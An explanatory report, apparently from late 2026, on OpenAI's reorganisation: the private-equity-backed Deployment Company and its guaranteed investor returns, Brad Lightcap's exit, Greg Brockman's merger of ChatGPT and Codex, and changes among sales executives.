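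The private equity firm TPG leads the investors, followed by Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield. The others include Goldman Sachs, SoftBank, Warburg Pincus and the Spanish bank BBVA. OpenAI counted 19 partners in its announcement but named only 15. Advent's copy of the announcement, *OpenAI launches the OpenAI Deployment Company to help businesses build around intelligence*, lists a sixteenth, Thrive.

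Three of the investors are consultancies: McKinsey, Capgemini and Bain & Company (a separate firm from Bain Capital). Their investment is a bit odd, because companies pay consultancies for much the same work that DeployCo plans to do. Axios's kinder explanation was that the consultancies would learn where OpenAI's technology was heading and could pass that on to clients. Its more cynical one was that OpenAI had persuaded them to help pay for their own replacement.

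### How DeployCo finds customers and what it does for them

A private equity firm usually controls the boards of the companies it owns, so their managers have good reason to listen when it recommends a supplier. OpenAI said that DeployCo's investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. DeployCo can reach these businesses through a few dozen people at the firms that own them, instead of approaching each one separately.

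This also helps with a weakness that Arun Chandrasekaran of the research firm Gartner saw in AI companies. He told The Wall Street Journal that they were technically strong but lacked a direct line to boards and top executives, according to a Chinese summary by 赵, *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*. OpenAI replied that it often talks to boards about AI, but private equity firms have direct access to the boards of companies they own because they appointed most of the members.

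The Next Web called these businesses a "captive" customer base, which is probably an overstatement. OpenAI's launch statement contains no promise that any of them will buy, and an owner that forced a bad product on one of its companies would damage its own investment.

Once a company signs up, DeployCo sends forward-deployed engineers to work inside it. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models*, described them as people who can talk to both technical and business staff and who build AI systems around the customer's actual work. They first look for where AI would be most valuable, then choose a small number of tasks with the customer's managers. They build and test a system for each task, and connect OpenAI's models to the customer's data, software and internal controls so that employees can use the system every day.

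BBVA is the best-documented case, though the engineer came from OpenAI's own team and not from DeployCo. BBVA's staff had worked for months on an AI tool for analysing credit risk. The OpenAI engineer suggested a different design, in which some AI agents check the output of others, and the tool's accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%. BBVA is an investor in DeployCo, so it has an interest in telling this story.

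The work needs a lot of people. Colin Jarvis, who runs OpenAI's in-house programme, told the Journal that a team usually has one to five engineers and stays for a few months to several years. If DeployCo had 300 engineers in teams of three, it could serve only 100 customers at once, or one in twenty of those 2,000 businesses.

That is probably why DeployCo began by buying other companies. It launched with a deal to buy Tomoro, a consulting firm with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists that had worked for Tesco and Virgin Atlantic. In July it agreed to buy a second firm, Northslope, which brought the number of engineers at DeployCo into the hundreds, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026). OpenAI also planned to lend DeployCo some of its engineers. But at the end of July, DeployCo was still choosing its first customers.

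### How each party gets paid

The investors have unusually good terms, with a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5% in exchange for a cap on their profits. OpenAI left both terms out of its announcement, but Axios reported them. The Next Web, citing Reuters, added that the 17.5% is an annual rate over five years and that OpenAI itself guarantees it.

The investors' $4 billion must grow to almost $9 billion after five years if the return compounds, or to $7.5 billion if it doesn't. OpenAI would have to make up any shortfall. Nobody has reported how high the cap is.

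OpenAI makes money from DeployCo both as its majority owner and by selling the models that DeployCo's engineers install. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches $4bn Deployment Company with TPG, Advent, Bain, and Brookfield* (2026), OpenAI expects the engineers to bring in more money than they cost by winning contracts that would otherwise have gone to Anthropic or to customers' own technical staff.

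The guarantee makes the investment look a lot like an expensive loan, which The Next Web thought might eventually interest accounting and securities regulators. It also argued that the investors would take an unusually large share of the gains if DeployCo did extremely well. That is hard to reconcile with the cap, since OpenAI should get most of what the venture earns above it. The danger for OpenAI is that DeployCo makes some money but less than the guarantee.

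TPG and the other investors were bringing customers as well as cash, and OpenAI may have agreed to the high return partly in exchange for those introductions. Peter McGoohan, a partner at TPG, told the Journal that the market for AI services could eventually reach hundreds of billions of dollars. If he is close to right, 17.5% a year could turn out to be cheap for OpenAI.

### An illustrative example

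The numbers in this example are invented. A private equity firm owns 20 companies and invests $100 million in DeployCo. It recommends DeployCo to all 20, and ten sign up. Each pays $3 million for the engineers' work, and then $1 million a year for OpenAI's models. The new systems cut each company's costs by $3 million a year, so its profit rises by $2 million a year after the model fees.

Private equity firms make much of their money by selling companies for more than they paid, and buyers often set the price as a multiple of annual profit. At ten times profit, each of these ten companies is now worth $20 million more, or $200 million in total. After the $30 million the companies spent on engineers, the firm is $170 million better off. Its $100 million stake in DeployCo also grows to at least $224 million over five years, if the guaranteed return compounds.

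OpenAI gets $10 million a year in model sales from a single relationship. Its costs may also fall, since engineers who have automated invoices at the first company can reuse much of that work at the second.

If the systems save nothing, the ten companies have wasted $30 million plus whatever they spent on models, and the private equity firm, as their owner, bears that loss. But the firm still gets its minimum return on the DeployCo stake, and OpenAI may have to pay for it. Because of the floor and the cap, the stake's value depends fairly little on whether the firm's own companies buy anything, so the firm's best reason to recommend DeployCo is that it expects the systems to work.

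### Anthropic's version

Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival for business customers, announced a similar venture the same week that OpenAI finalised DeployCo. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's partners in the $1.5 billion venture are Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs, and each of the three principal investors is contributing $300 million. Goldman Sachs is the only firm that backed both ventures.

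Both companies seem to have decided that selling to businesses one at a time was too slow. DeployCo raised far more money, but that doesn't show it was the better deal, because investors will put more into a venture that guarantees them a high return.

### Was the new job a demotion?

The special projects job was clearly a step down in rank. In March 2025 Lightcap had taken charge of OpenAI's day-to-day operations, which Nusca jokingly described as the work of a chief executive. By the middle of that year he had expanded the sales and customer support teams from about 50 people to more than 700, according to *突发：OpenAI“1号商务员工”离职，或将创业* (王, 2026), a Chinese report that drew on CNBC. He gave up those teams in April 2026. OpenAI later told Reuters that his responsibilities had moved away from the day-to-day management of its larger organisations, according to *Top OpenAI Executive Brad Lightcap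 Departs After Nearly Eight Years* (Ticong, 2026).

There is also some evidence that people at or near OpenAI were unhappy with its senior executives. In August, an unnamed source told Axios that the recent departures were seen as a "long-overdue clearing of underperforming leadership" (*OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026). I don't think this is strong evidence about Lightcap, since the source was talking about a group that included Simo, who had left because she was ill.

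The other reading is that Altman wanted his best negotiator on the company's most valuable deals. Simo's praise is weak evidence for this, because executives nearly always praise a colleague whose job they are changing. It is better evidence that Lightcap reported directly to Altman. DeployCo is also better evidence, because OpenAI is unlikely to have left a $4 billion negotiation to someone it thought was bad at his job.

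But DeployCo was much smaller than what Lightcap had been running. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in August, about 60 times as much as DeployCo. DeployCo could still matter a lot to OpenAI's sales, and someone had to negotiate the deal. It seems most likely that OpenAI no longer wanted Lightcap to run its operations but still trusted him to make deals.

### Why he left

Lightcap announced his departure in a note to staff and a post on X on 11 August. According to Forlini, he said he had spent the past few months "focused on the next horizon" and on problems that might "stand in the way" of OpenAI's goal of building AGI. He wrote that the world would need to get a few important new things right. He added that success in OpenAI's mission felt "within sight" and that he believed in the company "more than ever".

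Lightcap did not mention the April reshuffle or any disagreement in his farewell note. His silence is only weak evidence that the reshuffle had no link to his decision, since people rarely complain about an employer when they leave, particularly if they own shares in it. Ticong wrote that no credible reporting had linked the two.

The Next Web found the timing suspicious because OpenAI had reportedly filed confidentially for an IPO two months earlier, and executives don't usually leave just before one without a reason. But employees who leave a company generally keep the shares they have earned, so Lightcap could still profit from an IPO. He also announced his exit the day after OpenAI finished buying $7 billion of shares from its staff, and it would be normal to wait for that sale before leaving. Forlini thought he had probably made a lot of money from it, since two former employees told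 Fortune that many people had made around $10 million each.

Altman replied to Lightcap's post, although The Next Web also thought it unusual that he had made no public statement that a major outlet had carried. 王 reported that Altman thanked Lightcap for everything, said OpenAI could not have got this far without him, and looked forward to continuing to work with Lightcap, who had said that he was "not going far".

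The simplest explanation is that Lightcap had a new idea and, after April, little reason to stay. He no longer ran a large organisation, and the hardest part of his biggest deal was over. If he had still been chief operating officer, he might have had the same idea but stayed for the IPO. None of this is certain, and only Lightcap knows how much the April move influenced his decision to leave.

Lightcap planned to stay for a few more weeks and promised to share more soon, but he does not seem to have said publicly what the venture is since. 王 took the phrase "start something new" as a hint that Lightcap would found a company. Forlini suggested that the problems Lightcap had in mind might involve politics, infrastructure or public acceptance of AI, and thought it would be a major shock if he joined a competing lab. Lightcap's wording fits a company, a charity or a policy group about equally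 well.

### Who took over DeployCo?

OpenAI does not seem to have named anyone to replace Lightcap on DeployCo, and it told Reuters that it did not expect his exit to affect its teams. The most visible person at DeployCo is Arnaud Fournier, its chief technology officer since April. According to The Decoder, which called him OpenAI's "deployment chief", he was OpenAI's first forward-deployed engineer and helped found its team of them. He was already running the engineering side of DeployCo before Lightcap left, so the daily work probably changed very little.

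It is less clear who now handles the investors and any further deals. Brockman is one candidate because he took over OpenAI's revenue organisation in early July (Fortune, 2026). But OpenAI set up DeployCo as a standalone unit, and Lightcap reported to Altman, so Altman may have kept that work for himself.

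## What did Brockman do with OpenAI's products?

Greg Brockman completed most of the super app that Simo had planned, and reorganised OpenAI's product teams around Codex to do it. On 15 May 2026 he became the permanent head of product, and on 9 July OpenAI released a desktop program containing both ChatGPT and Codex. By mid-October more than 40 million people a week were using Codex or ChatGPT Work, a new version of Codex for office tasks. That is only about 3% of the number who use ChatGPT.

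### From Stripe to the data centres

Brockman had in effect run OpenAI once before. He dropped out of university in 2010 to become the fourth employee of the payments company Stripe, where he was the first chief technology officer. In 2015 he founded OpenAI with Altman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and others. In *Meet the power broker of the AI age*, Goldman (2025) wrote that Brockman acted as OpenAI's chief executive in the early years, while Altman was still running Y Combinator. Altman took the job in 2019. A former engineer told Goldman that Brockman took a single weekend to put together OpenAI's first commercial product, the API that lets outside developers use OpenAI's models in their own software.

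Brockman became president in May 2022. OpenAI (2022) said the new title reflected both his coding and his work on strategy. When the board fired Altman in November 2023, it also removed Brockman as a director, and he quit immediately. Both soon returned. Field argued in The Verge's *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner* that Altman learned during this episode that he could trust Brockman.

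Brockman's relationship with Altman was less clear by August 2024, when Brockman began a sabbatical. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent* that two other senior executives left OpenAI at about the same time. Some outlets wrote that Brockman and Altman had agreed on the break because Brockman's demanding style was causing tension. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that it was Brockman's own decision and that he had always said he would return. That autumn, The Information wrote that his return would test whether he could coexist with Altman.

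Two former employees' accounts give some support to the complaints about his style. One told Goldman that if something was moving too slowly, Brockman would take it over himself and go around people if he had to. The other said he chose carefully whom to assign to work with Brockman, because they would not be sleeping.

Brockman came back in November 2024 to run a new group called Scaling, which combined the engineers who train OpenAI's models with those who keep ChatGPT running. In 2025 he also led the building of data centres. By November 2025 OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion to 30 gigawatts of computing capacity. So when he took over product, he probably knew better than anyone else at OpenAI how much computing power each product used.

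### The end of the side quests

OpenAI had already decided to make fewer products when Brockman took charge of its product work. Altman declared a "code red" in December 2025 and told staff to refocus on ChatGPT, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI merges ChatGPT and Codex under Greg Brockman*. In March 2026 Simo warned staff about "side quests", which became the company's term for the projects it paused.

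The best known of these was Sora, an app that generated videos. The Next Web reported that it used enormous computing resources relative to its revenue. Closing it also lost OpenAI a planned $1 billion investment from Disney. Field was already covering Sora's end on the day of the April memo, so OpenAI decided to close it while Simo still ran product.

OpenAI also shelved a planned adult mode for ChatGPT after staff, advisers and investors objected, and halted OpenAI for Science, a separate scientific research effort.

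Three executives left in April. Bill Peebles had run Sora, and Kevin Weil, the former product chief, had moved to the science work. It is not surprising that they left once OpenAI had closed or halted their projects. (The Next Web called Weil the head of Sora, but The Verge listed him as vice-president of the science arm, which fits his move to the research side in 2025.)

The third to leave was Srinivas Narayanan, chief technology officer for business applications. His exit is harder to explain, because business software was one of OpenAI's priorities. He may have left partly because his boss, Lightcap, had just lost the job of chief operating officer, but this is a guess.

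### The super app plan

Simo also responded to the sprawl by combining products. In a March memo seen by The Wall Street Journal, she told staff that the company was "spreading our efforts across too many apps and stacks" (the software layers underneath a product), according to The Keyword. She added that this fragmentation was slowing OpenAI down and making it harder to reach the quality it wanted, as eWeek's *OpenAI Reportedly Unifies ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas in Desktop ‘Superapp’ Push* reported.

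OpenAI planned to first extend Codex from programming to other kinds of work, then merge it with the ChatGPT desktop app and the company's web browser, Atlas. The mobile app would stay as it was. The Keyword found no launch date.

Brockman was involved from the start. The Journal reported in March that he would oversee the product changes and the related reorganisation. When he took over from Simo about two weeks later, he took charge of the people he needed for a project he was already helping to run.

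### The reorganisation of 15 May

Brockman's temporary job became permanent six weeks after the April memo. The Verge's *OpenAI keeps shuffling its executives in bid to win AI agent battle* (2026) described him as officially in charge of all product work. In a memo to staff, he combined ChatGPT, Codex and the API into one organisation with four parts. AIChief listed the parts and their leaders.

| Part of the product organisation | Leader | Previous job |
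|---|---|---|
| Core product and platform | Thibault Sottiaux | Head of Codex |
| Products for critical business industries | Nick Turley | Head of ChatGPT |
| Consumer products for health, shopping and personal finance | Ashley Alexander | Vice-president of health products |
| Core infrastructure, advertising, data science and growth | Vijaye Raji | Chief technology officer of Applications |

Sottiaux gained the most. He had led a coding tool with a few million users and now led the core product for consumers, businesses and developers. *Meet the OpenAI Engineer Leading ChatGPT's Biggest Transformation Yet* noted that he would have to think about what ordinary people want from AI as well as what engineers want.

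Turley lost the most reach. He had overseen ChatGPT's growth to more than 900 million weekly users. His new area was very important to OpenAI's plans because businesses pay more per user, but it was a narrower job than running the company's main product.

This left Simo's role a bit unclear. OpenAI told TechCrunch that she had worked with Brockman on the changes and would be coming back, but someone else now permanently held the largest part of her job. The company may have had a different role in mind for her, or it may have already doubted that she would return full-time but not wanted to say so.

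### Why merge the products?

In the memo, Brockman attributed the merger to the company's bet on agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or spreadsheet. Codex had the best agent but lacked ChatGPT's user base. He wanted to "bring agents to ChatGPT scale" and thought OpenAI could do this faster with one platform than with two.

OpenAI's own staff had given it a reason to think this would work. Akshay Nathan, who leads core product engineering, said in Latent Space's *Codex from 0 to 10M Users* (2026) that employees in finance and marketing had taken up Codex and were strikingly proud of using it, even though it was designed for programmers. By June, people doing office work made up about 20% of Codex's users, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers.

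This is decent evidence of demand, but OpenAI's marketing staff, unlike typical office workers, can ask the people who built the tool for help.

Another reason was the shortage of computing power. Brockman said on a podcast that OpenAI did not have enough even for a personal assistant and Codex. The Next Web concluded that a company this short of resources cannot sustain separate teams for products that are becoming alike. This argument is only partly convincing, because a merger doesn't add chips, and building a spreadsheet for a customer takes about the same computing power whichever team made the app. But the merger saves engineers' time, and it let one person decide which products got the chips, since Brockman still ran infrastructure.

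OpenAI was also losing ground to competitors. According to estimates from the web traffic firm SimilarWeb, cited by The Next Web, ChatGPT's share of visits to AI services fell from 86.7% to 64.5% in a year, while Google's Gemini rose from 5.7% to 21.5%. ChatGPT's user numbers kept rising, but no longer as fast as the market. In coding, the startup Cursor had reached $2 billion in annualised revenue, and Anthropic's Claude Code was gaining business customers.

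### What changed for users

Suppose an accountant wants a report on why her department went over budget in May. Before the merger, she could paste some numbers into ChatGPT, ask for an explanation, and then build the spreadsheet and slides herself. She could also try Codex, but it was a separate program designed for writing software.

Since 9 July she has been able to switch from Chat to Work in the ChatGPT desktop app and give ChatGPT access to her files and email. It finds the numbers, makes the spreadsheet and drafts the slides, and asks for her approval before important steps. She can also schedule it to repeat this every month. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), the company's finance team used it this way to cut the time it takes to close the books each month from days to hours, though a launch announcement probably features the best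 examples.

Work and Codex are the same agent with different displays. Both use the same "harness", the software around a model that lets it open files, use tools and keep track of a long task. Nathan gave the example of asking for a retirement calculator. Codex shows the user each change to the underlying files, which a programmer would want to check, while Work hides those changes.

Nathan argued against keeping two separate apps because he expects AI to blur the line between jobs, so that someone who plans events one month might be building software the next. He said OpenAI could have kept them separate, and that the option was obviously attractive because developers already loved Codex. OpenAI tried to keep developers happy by letting them open the new app directly in Codex and keep the Codex icon.

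### What changed for the engineers

Because Work and Codex share a harness, engineers can make an improvement once and have it work in both. If they teach the agent to handle large spreadsheets, users of both benefit. With separate products, two teams would have had to build the feature, or one would have had to persuade the other to adopt its version.

OpenAI still has several separate teams. Nathan's group handles productivity, meaning both paid work and personal chores. Another group handles ordinary ChatGPT conversations, because hundreds of millions of people use those to search, learn or write messages. Other groups handle business features, infrastructure and the API.

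### What OpenAI released

The first stage of the plan came on 16 April, when OpenAI updated Codex so that it could operate other programs on a user's computer in the background, as Ars Technica's *New Codex features include the ability to use your computer* (2026) reported. Sottiaux told reporters that OpenAI was building the super app "out in the open" and would later broaden it beyond developers, according to AInauten's *OpenAI's latest Codex update builds the groundwork for its upcoming super app*. On 22 April, OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) announced Codex-powered agents that a whole team could share.

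By June the plan had grown. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI would also redesign its website and mobile app, and add coding tools, image generation and services from partners such as Canva and Booking.com.

OpenAI released ChatGPT Work on 9 July to paying customers on the web and mobile apps, and to everyone, including free users, on the desktop. The existing Codex program became the new ChatGPT desktop app when users updated it. Engadget's *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related* called it the long-awaited super app. OpenAI also said it would retire Atlas, with a target date of 9 August, and moved some of Atlas's features into a browser inside ChatGPT and a Chrome extension.

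The launch was somewhat confusing because tasks that a user started in Work on the web did not appear in Work on the desktop. The next day, the programmer Simon Willison quoted OpenAI's explanation and described it as an unsuccessful attempt at clarification (Willison 2026). OpenAI seems to have fixed the problem, since its help page *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app* describes these tasks as syncing between devices.

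### How many people use it?

All the user numbers come from OpenAI, mostly through news reports. CTV News covered the company's announcement of a billion users, and IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reported the figures from OpenAI's developer conference in September. The most recent count for Codex and Work is in 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), a Chinese article about Sottiaux's success with Codex.

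| Time in 2026 | ChatGPT | Codex and Work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late February | 900 million a week | | CTV News |
| Early March | | 1.6 million a week (Codex only) | Fortune |
| Early June | | Over 5 million a week (Codex only) | Fortune |
| Late July | Over 1 billion, including Codex and Work | 10 million | CTV News, Latent Space |
| Late September | Over 1.2 billion a week | Over 35 million a week | IT之家 |
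| Mid-October | | Over 40 million a week | 机器之心 |

The number of users jumped in July after OpenAI started counting people who used Work, which it had just offered to a very large number of ChatGPT customers. The jump therefore doesn't mean that Codex doubled its users in two weeks. The rise from 10 million to 40 million over the next three months is more impressive because both figures cover the same two products, though part of it may have come from OpenAI making Work available to more people.

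Brockman said he wanted agents to reach ChatGPT's scale, but in October ChatGPT still had about 30 times as many users as agents did. If the number of people using agents kept quadrupling every three months, it would close that gap in seven or eight months. That growth seems unlikely to last, since the keenest users usually come first.

ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users about seven months later than OpenAI had hoped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). Brockman ran product for nearly four of those seven months. ChatGPT then added another 200 million weekly users in about two months.

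### How close is it to the plan?

OpenAI carried out both stages of the March plan within four months, and went further than Simo had described by bringing agents to phones and the web. Simo had also wanted to merge Atlas with the other two products, but OpenAI instead put a browser inside ChatGPT and discontinued the separate Atlas program.

By the end of the year, OpenAI had only partly built the "unified" experience described in Brockman's memo. Codex still had its own view and history on the desktop, and according to the help page, users could not select it on the web or on a phone. OpenAI was also still investing in Codex as a separate product. On 4 November it announced that it would buy Pierre, a small company that makes tools for storing and reviewing code, to improve Codex.

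Big Technology's *OpenAI* (2026) reported on 3 November that Chat was merging with Work, which seems to be the next step toward a single product. The merger would also make OpenAI's user numbers harder to interpret. If every ChatGPT conversation can turn into a task for an agent, OpenAI could count all 1.2 billion users as agent users, including those who only want ordinary conversation.

### What was Simo's work and what was Brockman's?

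Before Brockman took over, Simo had narrowed the list of products and announced the super app, and Codex was growing fast. Fortune (2026) reported in early March that Codex's weekly users had more than tripled since the release of a new coding model a month earlier. The April update to Codex came only 13 days after Simo's memo, so engineers must have done most of the work on it while she was in charge.

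Brockman's clearest contribution was to have the leader of Codex run the core product and to move the head of ChatGPT elsewhere. This made it much more likely that the combined app would be built on Codex, with chat as one part of it. He was also in charge when OpenAI extended the plan to phones and gave up on Atlas.

The host of The Verge's August interview suggested a bigger change of direction, in which OpenAI had hired Simo to turn ChatGPT into an advertising-funded rival to Google and had since shifted its attention to Codex and business customers. This is partly right, but Simo had started the shift herself in March, and Raji's part of the organisation still included advertising. Field added that OpenAI had lately begun to emphasise consumers and hardware again, so that investors would not see it as a lagging copy of Anthropic.

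By then Brockman's responsibilities went well beyond products and included sales. But the May reorganisation may not have been entirely his idea, since OpenAI said Simo helped with it. If she had stayed well, OpenAI would probably still have released a combined app in 2026, because she had announced it and Brockman was already overseeing the work. It is much less certain that she would have taken ChatGPT away from Turley, who had reported to her since September 2025.

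## Who ran the business side, and did that arrangement last?

Three executives shared the business side from April 2026, an arrangement that lasted about three months. Denise Dresser ran sales, Jason Kwon looked after government work and marketing, and Sarah Friar helped oversee the business while remaining finance chief. In July Greg Brockman, who already ran products, took over the revenue organisation. A month later he replaced Dresser with Dali Rajic, a sales executive from the security company Wiz. Friar and Kwon each took on some of Simo's old duties, but Brockman now ran most of the commercial work.

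### Dresser's time in charge

Dresser had by far the biggest share of the work. Her organisation had roughly 1,200 people, according to Forlini (2026) in *Who is Dali Rajic, OpenAI’s new chief revenue officer?*, compared with about 700 in the sales and support teams Lightcap had built by mid-2025. She travelled constantly to meet possible customers, and one source described her as "almost like the most senior salesperson" in the organisation. A former employee said she worked around the clock and sometimes rang a colleague late on a weekend night for a long chat.

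The same person said Dresser pushed hard to change how the organisation worked, for example by trying to set up reliable, detailed reporting. Staff told Forlini that the constant change of the past few years was exhausting, so Dresser was at most one cause of it.

OpenAI also made her the public face of its business sales. She was the main presenter at an event on corporate AI use, where she interviewed Altman on stage, and she often spoke to reporters, according to Axios. Companies don't usually give that much exposure to someone they expect to remove, so OpenAI probably decided to replace her fairly late.

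Sales grew quickly while she was in charge. OpenAI's annualised revenue from business customers (a month's revenue multiplied by 12) rose 32% between June and July, mostly because of large companies. In August, OpenAI (2026) said more than two million businesses used its products, twice as many as a year earlier.

It is hard to say how much credit Dresser deserves for this, because OpenAI released ChatGPT Work on 9 July and a few large contracts can change one month's figure a lot. Still, there is no obvious sign in these results that the sales team was failing.

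### Zoph's exit from enterprise sales

Barret Zoph, an AI researcher, had returned to OpenAI in January and worked on selling its technology to large companies. He left again after five months, and OpenAI gave no public reason. WinBuzzer's *Barret Zoph Leaves OpenAI Again After Five-Month Return* (2026) dated his exit to 19 June and said his job had reportedly involved contracts, pricing, help with installing the technology, and customers' complaints.

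It is unclear how Zoph and Dresser had divided this work. Simo had put Dresser in charge of all the commercial teams in April, which may have left Zoph working for her or with less to do. According to WinBuzzer, his exit left open who was responsible for enterprise sales. That seems a bit overstated, because Dresser already ran a large sales organisation and was the obvious person to take over his customers. But a company negotiating with Zoph would have had to start again with somebody else, and then again with Dresser's successor two months later.

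### What Friar and Kwon did

Friar already had a full job preparing for OpenAI's IPO, and she and Altman disagreed about its date. Fortune reported in July that she was taking on some of Simo's responsibilities, and mentioned that the IPO was keeping her busy.

Kwon had a clearer assignment, covering government work, including OpenAI for Countries, and marketing. In May, OpenAI hired a permanent chief for the business half of marketing. Kwon also seems to have gained from Simo's departure. Fortune wrote that he and Brockman were splitting much of her role, while Friar took a smaller part.

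There is much less public evidence about how well Friar and Kwon did this work than about Dresser's performance, because sales chiefs' revenue figures leak, while the benefits of a government agreement can take years to appear. Both took on more responsibilities in July, but that is weak evidence that Altman was satisfied with them, since he had few other senior people left to choose from.

### How OpenAI divided Simo's job in July

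Simo told staff on 9 July that Brockman, Friar and Kwon would divide her responsibilities, Bloomberg reported, citing an internal memo. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, but The Wall Street Journal reported the same division, according to eWeek's *Fidji Simo Leaves Full-Time OpenAI Role to Prioritize Health* (2026). The Journal also reported that Dresser would report to Brockman.

That filled a gap in the April memo, in which Simo had made Dresser her direct report while going on leave. In eight months at OpenAI, Dresser reported first to Lightcap, then to Simo, who was on leave the entire time Dresser reported to her, and finally to Brockman.

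The three did not get equal responsibility. According to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026), CNBC reported on 10 July that Brockman would keep the ChatGPT product business and that his responsibilities included OpenAI's "most important and profitable projects". CNBC called him the "new second-in-command" and said OpenAI did not plan to hire a replacement for Simo.

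CNBC described Brockman as "second-in-command," though his title was still president and Altman was still chief executive. The description was fair because Brockman could now settle arguments between product and sales, as Simo had before her leave.

Suppose an insurance company will buy 10,000 ChatGPT licences only if OpenAI adds a feature for handling claims. In May, Dresser could have negotiated the price, but she would have had to persuade Brockman, who was not her boss, to build the feature. If he had refused, only Altman clearly had the authority to overrule him. From July, Brockman could approve both the price and the feature himself.

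He still ran the scaling organisation, so he could also decide whether another customer should get the chips that the insurer's staff would use.

### What the scaling organisation contains

OpenAI uses "scaling" to mean making its AI systems bigger, not expanding its sales. Brockman was already running the scaling organisation when Simo went on leave, so he did not take it over in April or July.

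By April 2026 he was responsible there for model training, the systems behind ChatGPT, data centres and security. The data centres involve a lot of dealmaking to secure land, electricity, chips and money, which is why Fortune (2025) called him OpenAI's "builder-in-chief".

The exact list of teams is uncertain and may have changed since. Wired described this side of Brockman's job only as "AI infrastructure" when it reported in May that he would also lead product strategy, in a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Greg Brockman Officially Takes Control of Products at OpenAI* (2026). By 1 September OpenAI's data centre chief had also left, after the company in effect split the job among three other executives, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*.

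Brockman told reporters at a meeting in July that in 2025 he had been very focused on computing power and getting models built, but that he was now focused on the "compute-powered economy", according to Axios. He seems to have meant an economy in which companies use AI, and therefore data centres, for most of their work. A source told Axios that he was meeting more customers and teams than ever.

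### Why did Dresser leave?

On 13 August OpenAI announced that Dresser was leaving after about eight months in the job and that Rajic would replace her. OpenAI wrote that Dresser would go "to pursue other opportunities" after a transition period, and credited her with building the sales team and strengthening relationships with major customers. In a LinkedIn post that Axios quoted, Dresser wrote that she had "made the difficult decision" to leave.

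Three months later, The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* gave a different account, reporting that Brockman phoned Dresser in August and told her that her time at OpenAI was ending.

The Information's account is more likely to be right. OpenAI named Dresser's successor, Rajic, in the same announcement, and recruiting the president of a large company normally takes weeks. CNBC reported that Josh Kushner, an investor in OpenAI, introduced Rajic to the company, and a source told Forlini that Brockman then decided to hire him. If Dresser had told Brockman privately in July that she wanted to leave, that would also explain why he had a successor ready, but he would then have had no need to give her the news in August.

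OpenAI's statement is compatible with this, because people who lose their jobs also pursue other opportunities. Dresser's statement that the decision was hers is harder to reconcile with it, though departing executives often say that. She did not respond to Forlini's request for comment.

The reason for replacing her is less clear. Underperformance, which one of Axios's sources blamed for that summer's departures, is a poor explanation in her case because business revenue grew. Axios also reported that she had helped OpenAI catch up with its competitors, and that Rajic's job was to make it grow much faster.

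OpenAI's announcement suggests a more specific reason. The company said that Rajic would build a "revenue operating system" and praised his experience of using metrics to run sales organisations. But Dresser had been trying to introduce detailed reporting herself. Brockman may have thought she was doing it too slowly, or he may have just wanted someone he had picked. He had been her boss for only about five weeks, a short time to judge a sales chief, although he had run product alongside her since April.

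Other people soon left too. Kaylin Voss, who ran sales in the Americas, resigned about a week after the head of sales left, having spent five months at OpenAI, according to The Information's *Key OpenAI Sales Executive Kaylin Voss Resigns*. She was going back to Salesforce, where she and Dresser had worked together. Shortly before resigning, Voss had told Forlini how her team divided customers by industry, such as telecommunications, retail and manufacturing.

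### How Rajic sells

Rajic started on 24 August. He was born in what is now Croatia, grew up in Germany and moved to the United States at 16. He led sales at AppDynamics, which makes software that monitors other software, and then at the security company Zscaler. In 2024 he joined Wiz, which Google bought in 2026 for $32 billion.

Rajic's security experience was part of his appeal to OpenAI. The company wants to sell businesses more help with preventing hacks, through a programme called Daybreak, and Rajic had spent seven years selling security products to similar customers.

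He is also a follower of a sales method called MEDDPICC, which salespeople at the software company PTC created in 1996. Each letter stands for something a salesperson should find out before treating a deal as likely. Take the insurance company again, with invented details:

| Part of the method | What the salesperson finds out |
|---|---|
| Metrics | ChatGPT should save each claims handler three hours a week |
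| Economic buyer | The finance chief controls the money |
| Decision criteria | The insurer cares most about price and the privacy of medical records |
| Decision process | It will run a two-month trial, and then a committee will vote |
| Paper process | Its lawyers need six weeks to review a contract |
| Identify pain | Customers are complaining about slow claims |
| Champion | The head of claims wants the product and will argue for it internally |
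| Competition | Anthropic is offering a trial too |

The deal can't close this month, because the trial and the legal review alone will take more than three months. A salesperson who has met only the enthusiastic head of claims might expect it to, but can use the method to see that it won't. If 1,000 salespeople check their deals this way, the company can forecast its revenue much more accurately.

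Rajic measures the salespeople in a similar way. His former colleagues told Forlini that he tracks figures such as how many first meetings and product demonstrations new recruits have arranged, and uses them to predict within a few months who will succeed. He quickly removes those who seem unlikely to. This should work well for sales that follow a regular pattern, but it could be a mistake with someone who spends a year on one enormous contract and so has few meetings to show for it.

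OpenAI also hired RPT Partners, which advises companies on sales strategy, to help build the team. The Stack seemed a little surprised that OpenAI wanted outside advice, given Rajic's experience. One of Forlini's sources wondered whether Rajic would still be there in 12 or 18 months or would burn out like so many others at OpenAI.

### McCarthy and Hazelbaker

Rajic made his first major hire within a month, bringing in Brian McCarthy for the new post of vice president of worldwide sales. Forlini (2026) reported the hire on 17 September in *OpenAI hires Brian McCarthy from SpaceX as its VP of worldwide sales*. McCarthy had run sales at the coding company Cursor and joined SpaceX when it bought Cursor in August. He had earlier worked for Rajic at AppDynamics.

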